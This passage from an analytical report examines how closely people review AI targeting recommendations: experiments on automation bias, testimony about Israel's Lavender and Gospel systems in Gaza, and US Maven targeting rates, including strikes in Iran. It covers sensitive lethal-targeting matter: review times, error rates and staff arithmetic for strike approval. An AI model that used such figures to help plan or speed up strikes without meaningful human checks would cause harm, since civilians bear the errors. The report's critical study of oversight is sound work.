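Reviewers who become more sceptical as expected collateral damage rises can still miss errors in identifying the target or estimating the harm. An officer who refuses to bomb a house because 20 civilians may die has made an important judgement about the harm, but may not know whether the man inside is a militant. The officer also knows about the 20 civilians only if the system's estimate is right. If the system wrongly shows no civilians in the house, the officer loses that reason for caution. Scepticism that depends on expected harm therefore gives the least protection when the estimate is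 too low.

Rejecting AI advice can also increase the number of mistakes, as when participants turn down a strike based on accurate software but approve the same strike based on a less accurate human report. The experiment was not designed to establish which source was more accurate, so it cannot show whether the preference for human intelligence would save lives.

### How explanations affect approval

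The Israeli study's abstract reports that "explainable AI" features reduced participants' aversion to acting on AI advice and encouraged them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes a stronger claim, that more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between AI and human intelligence.

An officer who sees only "militant, 87%" can do little except accept or reject the number. Showing the phone records, messages and sightings that produced it lets the officer look for weak evidence. The officer might also reasonably approve a strike that would have seemed too risky without those details.

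Higher approval is an improvement only if it comes mainly from correct recommendations. If explanations raised approval from 60% to 80% for correct and wrong recommendations alike, reviewers would approve 80 of every 100 wrong recommendations instead of 60. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to attach explanations to both kinds of recommendation and compare the change in approval for each.

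Research outside targeting suggests that the type of explanation matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A list of sources that a reviewer can open is therefore probably more useful than a fluent paragraph explaining the system's confidence.

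If reading an explanation adds one minute to each of 1,000 recommendations an hour, the headquarters needs 24 more reviewers on duty at 70% utilisation. Without the extra staff, reviewers would have to skip the explanations or spend a minute less on other checks.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the evidence participants had probably explains much of the difference. In the drone simulations, the symbol had vanished and participants remembered it only faintly. In the aircraft task, participants could see wings and tails, and the Australian cadets watched the stranger throughout the clip. People rely on advice when they are unsure, as the less confident participants in the drone simulations did. In target review, identifying a tank in clear footage resembles the aircraft task, but a reviewer judging a claim that a man belongs to an armed group may be nearly as uncertain as someone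 trying to remember a symbol.

Warning people that the machine can err seems less important. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning made cadets ignore the labels, but the robot in the drone simulations also warned participants that it was fallible, and most gave way to it anyway. They did so even though they always committed to an answer before seeing the advice, as Ghanem recommends for reviewers who want to stay independent of a machine. Answering first offers little protection if the reviewer has almost nothing to base the answer on.

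Military training may help, but comparing the studies cannot isolate its effect, because the Australian cadets differed from the students in the drone simulations in their task and the kind of advice they received as well as their training. Only Kahn and colleagues gave soldiers and civilians the same task. Most of the soldiers whose answers researchers could score were in their early twenties and had not yet served as officers. An intelligence analyst who has spent ten years reading intercepts might do better or worse.

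The studies also measured different decisions. Identifying an aircraft is a factual question, while approving a strike requires both accepting the identification and deciding that the attack is worth the harm. A participant could believe the AI completely and still refuse to approve a strike, so a low approval rate in Israel is consistent with a high rate of changed identifications in the drone simulations.

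#### The accuracy of the advice

None of the experiments reproduced the experience of working for months with software that is usually right. The robot in the drone simulations gave random advice, and the advice about aircraft was right about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors when automation is constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Short experiments may therefore understate how much reviewers come to rely on software after a long run of good recommendations.

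The random errors in these experiments may also have been easier to reject than real ones, since targeting software would probably make mistakes when the evidence is misleading, such as when an aid worker's movements resemble a courier's.

#### What the dispute comes down to

The experiments refute the claim that people inevitably approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky is right that the size and direction of the effect are empirical questions. The results from soldiers so far are more favourable than many legal scholars expected, but they only weakly support the opposite claim, that soldiers' scepticism makes review effective. The two studies that compared soldiers' decisions with a right answer used brief pictures and clips, and in one of them cadets apparently shot most of the people carrying cameras.

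Kahn and colleagues point out that bad decisions can also occur when no individual is biased, if standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer may doubt a recommendation, and say so in a survey, but still approve the strike because headquarters has ordered staff to accept every match above a certain score.

Shereshevsky criticizes the automation bias argument but considers the pace and scale of target production a more profound risk. This concern rests on theory rather than experiment. Commanders have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and software that produces many more targets could remove that restraint. A reviewer who catches every factual error would not prevent this, because it could happen even if every target is correctly identified.

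### Review time, quotas and long shifts

The experiments provide very little evidence about what happens when recommendations arrive faster than people can check them. The table lists the conditions participants worked under.

| Study | Time for each decision | Required number of approvals or decisions per hour | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No deadline once the last photograph appeared | None | 12 rounds |
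| Horowitz and Kahn | Limits of 10 or 7 seconds in the aircraft task | None | 10 rounds after practice |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same limits | None | Median of 12 minutes for the whole survey |
| Shandler and colleagues | No time limit reported | None reported | Not reported |
| Dobos and colleagues | Clips of about 20 seconds | None | 12 clips, about four minutes of video |

Only the aircraft task had more than one time limit, and changes to the limit were combined with hiding features of the aircraft to vary the difficulty. Kahn and colleagues report no separate effect of having seven seconds instead of ten. Even a clear effect would be weak evidence about how reviewing a target folder for 20 seconds differs from reviewing it for five minutes.

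**None of the five studies tested the central question about high-rate review, which is whether people catch fewer wrong targeting recommendations as their decision rate rises.** The experiments on faces, tumours and puzzles suggest that rushed people rely more on advice, but none of the five compared soldiers who had ample time with soldiers who had a queue of cases and a commander waiting for results.

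*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) repeats the figure of 20 seconds that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had to validate a target. The Australian clips were the same length, but the task was very different. The cadets watched the person they might shoot, and the decisive evidence was in the picture. Someone who validates a name on a list has to judge evidence that other people and machines collected earlier, most of which may not be on the screen.

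Fatigue is another gap, though an experiment on detecting undersea threats offers some evidence. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that tired participants used automatic cues much as they did when alert and detected threats no worse with them, but became more confident in their false alarms. If target reviewers respond the same way, a headquarters could see a steady approval rate through a night shift while reviewers became more confident in their mistakes. It would then be unwise to seek second opinions only on cases where reviewers felt unsure.

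*Robots in the moral loop* shows that longer studies with soldiers are possible. In it, 62 military cadets worked for three months in a realistic command centre with a human or robot assistant that helped with intelligence gathering, threat analysis and target validation. A similar exercise could raise the number of targets per hour each week, include recommendations known to be wrong, and record how many of these the cadets rejected. Each session would also need to last a full shift, since a reviewer who can handle one target a minute for 15 minutes may not be able to keep up that pace for eight hours.

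## Testimony about review times in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long a person spends reviewing an AI-recommended target is 20 seconds, and it comes from one Israeli intelligence officer. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, quotes this officer and five others. All six are anonymous, served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and had used AI to find people to attack.

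### Lavender and Gospel

Lavender marks people. According to Abraham's sources, it learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald also carried, adds that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phone numbers.

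Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak but grew and shrank as officers changed the threshold. They lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system also returned police officers and civil defence workers.

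Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures, such as tunnels. A third program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. The 20-second account concerns people marked by Lavender, so it is not evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing the buildings Gospel proposed.

Estimates of how much Gospel sped up target production vary widely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and the machine generated 100 a day, which is 730 times as many. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, gave a lower estimate in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He said 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and its associated systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to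 120 times as fast.

Neither estimate implies a review of a few seconds. If Mimran's 20 officers spent eight hours a day for 11 days checking only those 200 suggestions, they would have almost nine hours of staff time per suggestion.

### Where the 90% accuracy figure comes from

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people wrongly identified.

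That number is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. Changes to the threshold could affect the number more. For example, if 27,000 names had a 10% error rate and officers then lowered the threshold, adding 10,000 weaker matches with a 30% error rate, the full list would contain 5,700 wrong names, or about 15%.

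Any error rate also depends on how an error is defined. Hamas also ran Gaza's civilian government, so a checker who looked for any affiliation with Hamas might have counted a police officer as a correct match. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

The figure of 3,700 is the number of wrong names on a list. It does not measure how many people were killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on correctly identified militants.

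### What the officer checked in 20 seconds

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the person was a man, which he could usually tell from a recording of the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings have no female members.

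This check could catch some errors, such as when a militant had given his phone to his wife. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant passed his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The check could not catch those. Even if a quarter of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women and officers noticed every one, 2,775 men would remain, and listening longer for a male voice would not have revealed those errors.

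After the 20 seconds, the decision to attack also involved an examination of collateral damage, but Abraham's sources said that the army had automated much of that as well. Software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that was thought to have left. If that share was half, a house with ten prewar residents counted as five people, even if several displaced families had moved in. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

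The sources also said the army set a fixed limit on the number of civilians it would accept killing in an attack on a suspected junior militant. Two said the limit was 15 or 20 in the first weeks. A fixed limit saves time because nobody has to weigh each case, but it also removes one point at which a reviewer might have reconsidered it.

According to the sources, the army stopped checking who had died in attacks on junior targets. If so, it had no routine way to learn how many of its approvals were wrong, and no evidence from the strikes to show whether the 90% figure still held.

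### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) call the claim that AI selects targets autonomously "completely false". Their fullest reply, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (last updated in October 2026), describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research.

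Under the procedures the IDF describe, a trained analyst must identify every target. The analyst examines the basis and validity of any suggestion from Gospel and cannot rely on it alone. Inclusion in Lavender also cannot be the sole basis for treating a person as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. An operational commander separately decides whether to attack, after considering legal, operational and humanitarian advice. The procedures require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and do not allow approval by category. The IDF argue that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

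In an earlier response to the Guardian, which had reported on the same testimony, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" and not a list of operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reports that the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani made similar points and said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every intelligence target.

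The denial that the IDF uses AI to make such predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science centre. In footage obtained by Abraham, the officer describes a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, then ranks the results against a threshold. The officer did not name Lavender, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The military told The National, for *Data-driven deaths* (2025), that Lavender creates "a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into".

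The two sides therefore disagree less about what the software does than the word "database" suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides mainly disagree about what officers did with a recommendation. The IDF describe what the rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they themselves did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them. The IDF's replies include no review times or rejection rates, which would answer the testimony most directly.

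### Later reporting

In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite Dwoskin's investigation, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

Dwoskin describes much longer reviews. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli "target factory" around the clock. Many of its analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and this vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the rules had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. Requiring even one piece is a far more demanding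 check than confirming the target's sex.

But the same article supports Abraham's account. One person told Dwoskin that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person considered it acceptable to halve the intelligence work in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work". A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

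Dwoskin's reporting is good evidence that 20 seconds was not the standard for every target. But it does not justify calling the testimony incorrect, because it includes a second account of the same minimal check. The explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer is also compatible with that check, because a commander may decide that analysts need not verify each name precisely because he accepts a 90% accuracy rate.

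Other investigations support the claim that officers were under pressure to find targets quickly. In the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reports that an order on the first day of the war allowed officers to endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. According to Common Dreams, the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including 25 who had helped approve or vet targets. The Times found that the air force quickly went through its list of carefully vetted targets and then pressed for thousands of new ones.

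#### Disclosures since 2025

In an Associated Press investigation, Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) cite a source who said that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, whereas the military now approves hundreds with the help of AI. With 20 people working an eight-hour day, the old process could take 160 hours of staff time. Fortune (2025), which carried the investigation, also reports that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the war. That figure shows how far the military had come to depend on commercial AI, but it does not measure how people reviewed targets.

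The National repeated the 20-second figure in July 2025 and presented it as one of its findings. Its source for the figure is an analyst at Chatham House, a British think tank, who introduced it with "I've heard". The analyst was probably repeating the 2024 testimony, not providing new confirmation. The National also quotes an Israeli source involved in AI and intelligence, who accepted that people make mistakes in combat but called it "fantastical" to suggest that AI was killing many innocent people.

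In a later podcast interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that for many months the only supervision was the check that a target was male and the collateral damage estimate. In his 2024 article, however, one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. Others said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and that the tracking programs came to include everyone on those lists a few weeks later. The sources also said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes. The testimony therefore leaves open whether the practice lasted for weeks or months.

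### What anonymous testimony can establish

A few credible witnesses can establish that something happened. Officers who worked with the system described a check limited to the target's sex, as did a person who spoke to a different newspaper. Some of the officers were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and not all of them were critics. One defended the use of Lavender's lists, arguing that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. Because defenders of the practice also described it, critics are less likely to have invented it.

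The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker than the evidence for the minimal check. Several of Abraham's sources described the check, but he attributes the figure to one officer speaking about his own work. In the podcast interview, Abraham says that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim. The Guardian's version, as UPI quotes it, has the same wording, so it appears to come from the same person. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether any of Abraham's six also spoke to Dwoskin.

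Testimony from six people cannot show what was typical. Even if all six had worked in the 300-person target factory, they would have been 2% of its staff. They were also not a random sample, because Abraham found sources through chains of acquaintances and was looking for evidence of war crimes. An officer who spent three hours on every file would have had less reason to talk to him and less chance of appearing in the story. Military censorship distorts the record further, since Israeli law requires +972 to submit such articles to a censor, who can remove passages, and forbids the magazine to disclose what was cut.

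An average review time would also hide the most important difference, which is between senior commanders and junior militants. The officer who defended the practice said that it was worth spending an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. Suppose reviewers spent 20 seconds on each of 90 people and five hours on each of ten others. The average would be about 30 minutes, which would suggest careful review even though most people on the list had received almost none.

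*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives them full access to its systems. Access to the logs might be enough to assess the claims about review times.

### Capacity and priorities

It appears feasible to review each of the 37,000 names on the list individually. The table shows how long it would take to review them all once, if reviewers worked eight hours a day without pause.

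| Review time | Total staff time | 50 reviewers | 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day | Under an hour |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 5 days | Under a day |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 15 days | 3 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 463 days | 77 days |

At 70% utilisation, 50 reviewers would need 22 days instead of 15 to review each name for ten minutes. This would take substantial effort, but a large military could manage it. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Spending five hours on every name would not have been feasible during the first weeks of the war.

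Nobody had to review the whole list before the first attack, either. The IDF said it had struck 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023, or about 440 a day, including all kinds of targets and not only people marked by Lavender. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 14 people working eight-hour shifts at 70% utilisation, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 40. The Israeli historian Adam Raz told Dwoskin that he calculated a peak rate of about two targets a minute. At that rate, ten-minute reviews would require 29 people on duty, or about a tenth of the target factory's staff.

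The number of targets B. described also does not by itself explain a 20-second check. If "dozens" a day meant 60, his checks took 20 minutes in total. If he had spent 70% of an eight-hour shift on them, he could have given each person more than five minutes, though he must have had other duties.

The sources mostly explain the short reviews as a choice. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets, and that checks became shorter once the system seemed to be right most of the time. He also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Grief and anger can distort a reviewer's judgement, which is a serious argument for using software but a weaker one for omitting the review, because a second person could have checked the evidence without knowing the system's score. Israeli personnel were reluctant to accept AI advice in an experiment, but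 such reluctance offers little protection if reviewers only have to check the target's sex.

These calculations assume that the reviewers could understand the intercepted phone calls. Dwoskin reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had cut its Arabic specialists before the war, and that an internal audit found that some of its language software misinterpreted key slang. There may therefore have been far fewer competent reviewers than the headcount. People also changed addresses and phones constantly, so a name that passed review in October might have needed another check in November.

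Still, the potential benefit was large relative to the extra time needed. Reviewing each of the 37,000 names for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would take 5,961 more hours. If the longer review caught half of the 3,700 wrong names, it would take a little over three extra hours of staff time for each person removed from the list.

Reviewers could have checked a man's identity while his name was in the tracking system, because only the check on his location had to wait until he came home. Delay at that point may let a militant leave and survive to fight, but the location check did not always have to be made in seconds. One officer told Abraham about a man whom the system placed at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

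## Targeting rates reported by the US military

US officials and reporters have mostly published the rate at which a staff handles targets or a force strikes them, and they rarely say how many people share the work. The dispute over Gaza, by contrast, centres on how long one officer spent on each target.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project until late 2021. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an excerpt from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that Cukor and his backers always intended to use AI for targeting as well as surveillance.

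Palantir, a data analytics company, built the Maven Smart System (MSS), the software platform that grew out of the project. MSS puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and staff can use it to follow a target from detection to strike. A separate tool, NGA Maven, analyses imagery for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). People often call both tools "Maven", so a rate for Maven can refer to detecting objects in images or to the whole process from detection to strike.

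In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon has since barred the company and recruited other suppliers.

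MSS had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026. Many of these users presumably never review a target, since the platform also shows information such as weather and troop locations.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Participants find possible targets, identify them, narrow them down to the lawful ones, rank those, assign them to firing units and fire. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

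*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps' first test of MSS, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 a cell of 20 was doing work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco, who published the comparison in 2024, notes that the 2003 cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

People usually quote this comparison without the number of targets either cell handled. If both handled the same number in the same time, the newer cell spent a hundredth of the staff time on each, so a target that took 50 hours of work in 2003 would take half an hour. The saving could have come from collecting data, passing messages, checking evidence or all three. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and in an exercise no civilians live near the targets and a wrong approval kills no one.

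In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that one targeting cell in the exercises had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. Any review of a new detection has to fit within that interval, so the figure is an upper limit on review time rather than a measure of it.

The limit has sometimes been far lower. US staff used Maven to find Russian forces for Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it. Nobody could have read a target folder in that time, though reviewers may not need one for a tank in a column that analysts have been tracking all morning.

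### The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour counts both dismissed and chosen targets. In May 2025, Whitworth said that leaders were still trying to reach it.

The goal changed as others repeated it. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) described it as a team of 20 or fewer identifying and striking 1,000 targets an hour. This version adds the exercise cell's staffing to the goal and leaves out decisions to dismiss a target. A unit that dismissed nine in ten candidates would make 1,000 decisions but order only 100 strikes.

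At 1,000 decisions an hour, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each. At 70% utilisation, a staff of 20 would allow about 50 seconds of one person's time per decision, and the 2,000 people of the 2003 cell would allow 84 minutes. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander reviewed each target and split the 50 seconds evenly, each would have about 17 seconds.

The goal looks more achievable if most of the decisions are easy. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obvious false detections, such as a farm trailer that the software labelled as a rocket launcher, and a reviewer can dismiss each in ten seconds. The same 20 people would then have almost seven minutes for each of the remaining 100. Seven minutes is still a short time to review a building full of people, but it allows more scrutiny than approving a target every few seconds. Judging the goal therefore requires knowing how many candidates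 staff dismiss and how long the difficult ones take.

### One officer's rate of 80 an hour

The US figure closest to a review time is a rate for a single targeting officer. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, reported that an officer could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the officer would have 45 seconds per target with Maven and two minutes without it.

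The officer described agreeing with the software's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) also quotes this phrase from Manson's book. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's description of what appears to be the same man, an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later changed his mind. He had little information about why the machine had flagged each target.

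This is one officer's account of his own top speed. He may have been confirming detections, for which 45 seconds can be enough, before vetting, legal advice and the commander's decision. To reach 80 an hour, he would have had to work without a pause. If he worked 70% of the time, he would average 56.

If this officer was already signing off a target every two minutes without Maven, quick approval predated the AI, and the software increased the number of targets he approved. If 10% of targets were wrong and he caught half of those at either speed, he would approve 1.5 wrong targets an hour without Maven and four with it. To keep the number of wrong approvals per hour the same, he would have to raise his catch rate from 50% to about 81%.

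### From under 100 targets a day to 5,000

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had taken the US from "being able to hit" fewer than 100 targets a day to being able to hit 1,000, and that adding language models had raised this to 5,000. These are figures for capacity, and they all come from that one official. GZERO Media reports the 1,000 and 5,000 figures as targets the system can process, while CSIS treats them as increases in targeting speed. Their meaning is therefore uncertain, because hitting a target requires an aircraft or missile and processing one does not.

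Kraus reports that from the spring of 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps passed "points of interest" to Ukraine, which were possible targets with slightly imprecise locations. On some days it passed along 70 with Maven's help, and its record for one day was 267. The Ukrainians then decided what to attack.

The table converts the staff figures to a common basis by assuming that 20 people are on duty at all times at 70% utilisation. The 20 is taken from Scarlet Dragon for comparison, since nobody has published how many people did the work counted in the daily figures.

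| Figure | Kind of figure | Average per hour | Staff time for each, with 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Goal | 1,000 | 50 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day | Capacity with language models | 208 | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day | Capacity with computer vision | 42 | 20 minutes |
| Under 100 targets a day | Capacity before computer vision | Under 4.2 | Over 3 hours |
| 267 points of interest in a day | Record day for Ukraine | 11 | 76 minutes |

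The goal of 1,000 an hour is almost five times the highest claimed capacity and 90 times the rate on the record day for Ukraine. Using that figure to describe how US forces work now considerably overstates their pace.

Careful review would be possible even at 5,000 targets a day. If each target took one person half an hour, the staffing formula gives 149 reviewers on duty at a time, or about 300 in 12-hour shifts. A military that once put 2,000 people in a targeting cell could supply 300 reviewers. But using that many would give up much of the saving in staff, which is one of the software's main attractions.

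### Strikes in Iran

The largest counts of actual strikes come from the war that began on 28 February 2026. There were more than 1,000 on the first day, or about 42 an hour, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 14 an hour, according to a White House statement of 8 April that Klare cites. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total for the first month, which would raise the average to about 18 an hour.

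The pace slowed after the opening days. Manson recalled a total of about 6,000 targets after ten days, or 25 an hour. If that is right, US forces struck the remaining 7,000 at about ten an hour. The pace would probably fall this way if the staff began the war with a long list of prepared targets, attacked those first and then had to find more. But weapons shortages, the availability of aircraft or a change in orders could also have slowed it.

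#### Why strike totals do not reveal review time

The number of targets struck on the first day of a war does not measure how much review each one received, because preparation may have begun years earlier. If 50 analysts had spent 70% of their working time on 1,000 targets for 100 working days before the war, each target would have received 28 hours of staff time. At the other extreme, one officer who signed off a target every 45 seconds could have approved all 1,000 in twelve and a half hours.

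The types of target suggest that the amount of preparation varied. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Staff could have prepared many of the industrial cases well in advance because factories don't move. Some air defence launchers are mobile, and Manson points out that some of the targets struck in Iran may have been dynamic. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets were planned and how many were dynamic.

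Early preparation allows more time for review but also more time for the evidence to go out of date. According to a preliminary US assessment reported by Klare, intelligence maps did not show that a site in Minab, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. A target folder that took 28 hours to build may need another hour of checking on the day of the attack, and a strike total does not show whether anyone did this check.

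The totals also leave out every candidate target that staff rejected. If they rejected two for each one they approved, they made about 3,000 decisions to produce the first day's strikes. Without the number of rejections, outsiders cannot calculate even the average time per decision.

The average strike rates in Iran were low enough that a large staff could have spent more than a few seconds reviewing each target. With no advance preparation, half an hour of one person's time per target would have required 30 reviewers on duty on the first day and an average of 11 over the 38 days. Those numbers would triple if an analyst, a lawyer and a damage specialist each needed half an hour. The work would have arrived in bursts, and rejected candidates would have added to it, but a force of this size could have supplied that many reviewers.

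O'Connor reports that former officials think the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This could be true of a particular team at a particular step. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that to find out, the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Some people have argued to Manson that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data. If they are right, the military may already have the records it would need to provide both figures.

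### The argument that AI removes only clerical work

Supporters of Maven respond to worries about speed by arguing that the software saves time on everything except judgement. Before MSS, analysts might consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes paper printouts from terminals in different places. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that people had moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems to get from a target to a strike. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports a similar estimate that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

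Cukor said in March 2026 that before these technologies people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS, which quotes him, concludes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgement. It bases this conclusion on what the software does, and does not cite a measurement of the decisions.

Moving data by hand also causes mistakes, so removing that work could make targeting safer. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device ran out of power. It reset to its own location when it came back on, and the missile hit the US forces who had called for it. A system that compared the coordinates with the positions of friendly troops might have prevented this. But the wrong coordinates came from a machine, and a person who checked them before sending them could also have caught the error.

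#### How much speed the argument can explain

If analysts spend a share c of their time collecting data, and software removes all of that work, the same analysts can handle 1/(1 − c) times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one. With Cukor's estimate of 97% for c, they could handle about 33 times as many. Any larger increase would reduce the time they spend analysing each target.

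| Reported change | Increase in targets per person | Most analysis time per target, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, from 30 to 80 an hour | 2.7 times | 12.5 times as much |
| Capacity, from 100 to 1,000 a day | 10 times | 3.3 times as much |
| Capacity, from 100 to 5,000 a day | 50 times | Two thirds as much |
| A targeting cell, from 2,000 people to 20 | 100 times | One third as much |

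The argument works well for the smaller increases but not for the largest. A tenfold rise could leave people with more than three times as much time to think about each target. But in a cell of 2,000 people, 3% of the working time equals 60 people analysing full-time, which a cell of 20 cannot match even if its members do nothing else.

These results are rough. Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general, and the 2003 cell surely included people who did no analysis. The middle two rows also assume that the number of staff did not change. The argument is weaker if Cukor's figure is too high. If the true share were 80%, software could raise output only fivefold before it cut into analysis.

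The 97% estimate probably doesn't fit the officer who signed off 80 targets an hour. If he had spent 97% of his two minutes per target collecting data, he would have had under four seconds to judge each one before Maven was introduced. It is more plausible that other people did most of the collecting. He could have gone from two minutes to 45 seconds without losing any time for judgement only if he had previously spent at least 75 seconds per target on clerical tasks. Nobody has published a breakdown of how he used that time.

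Defenders could reply that people need less time for analysis because Maven now also does part of it, such as ranking targets. This may be a reasonable division of labour, but it abandons the original claim. Once software takes over some of the judgement, the case for speed depends on how well it does this and whether people catch its mistakes.

#### Cross-checking

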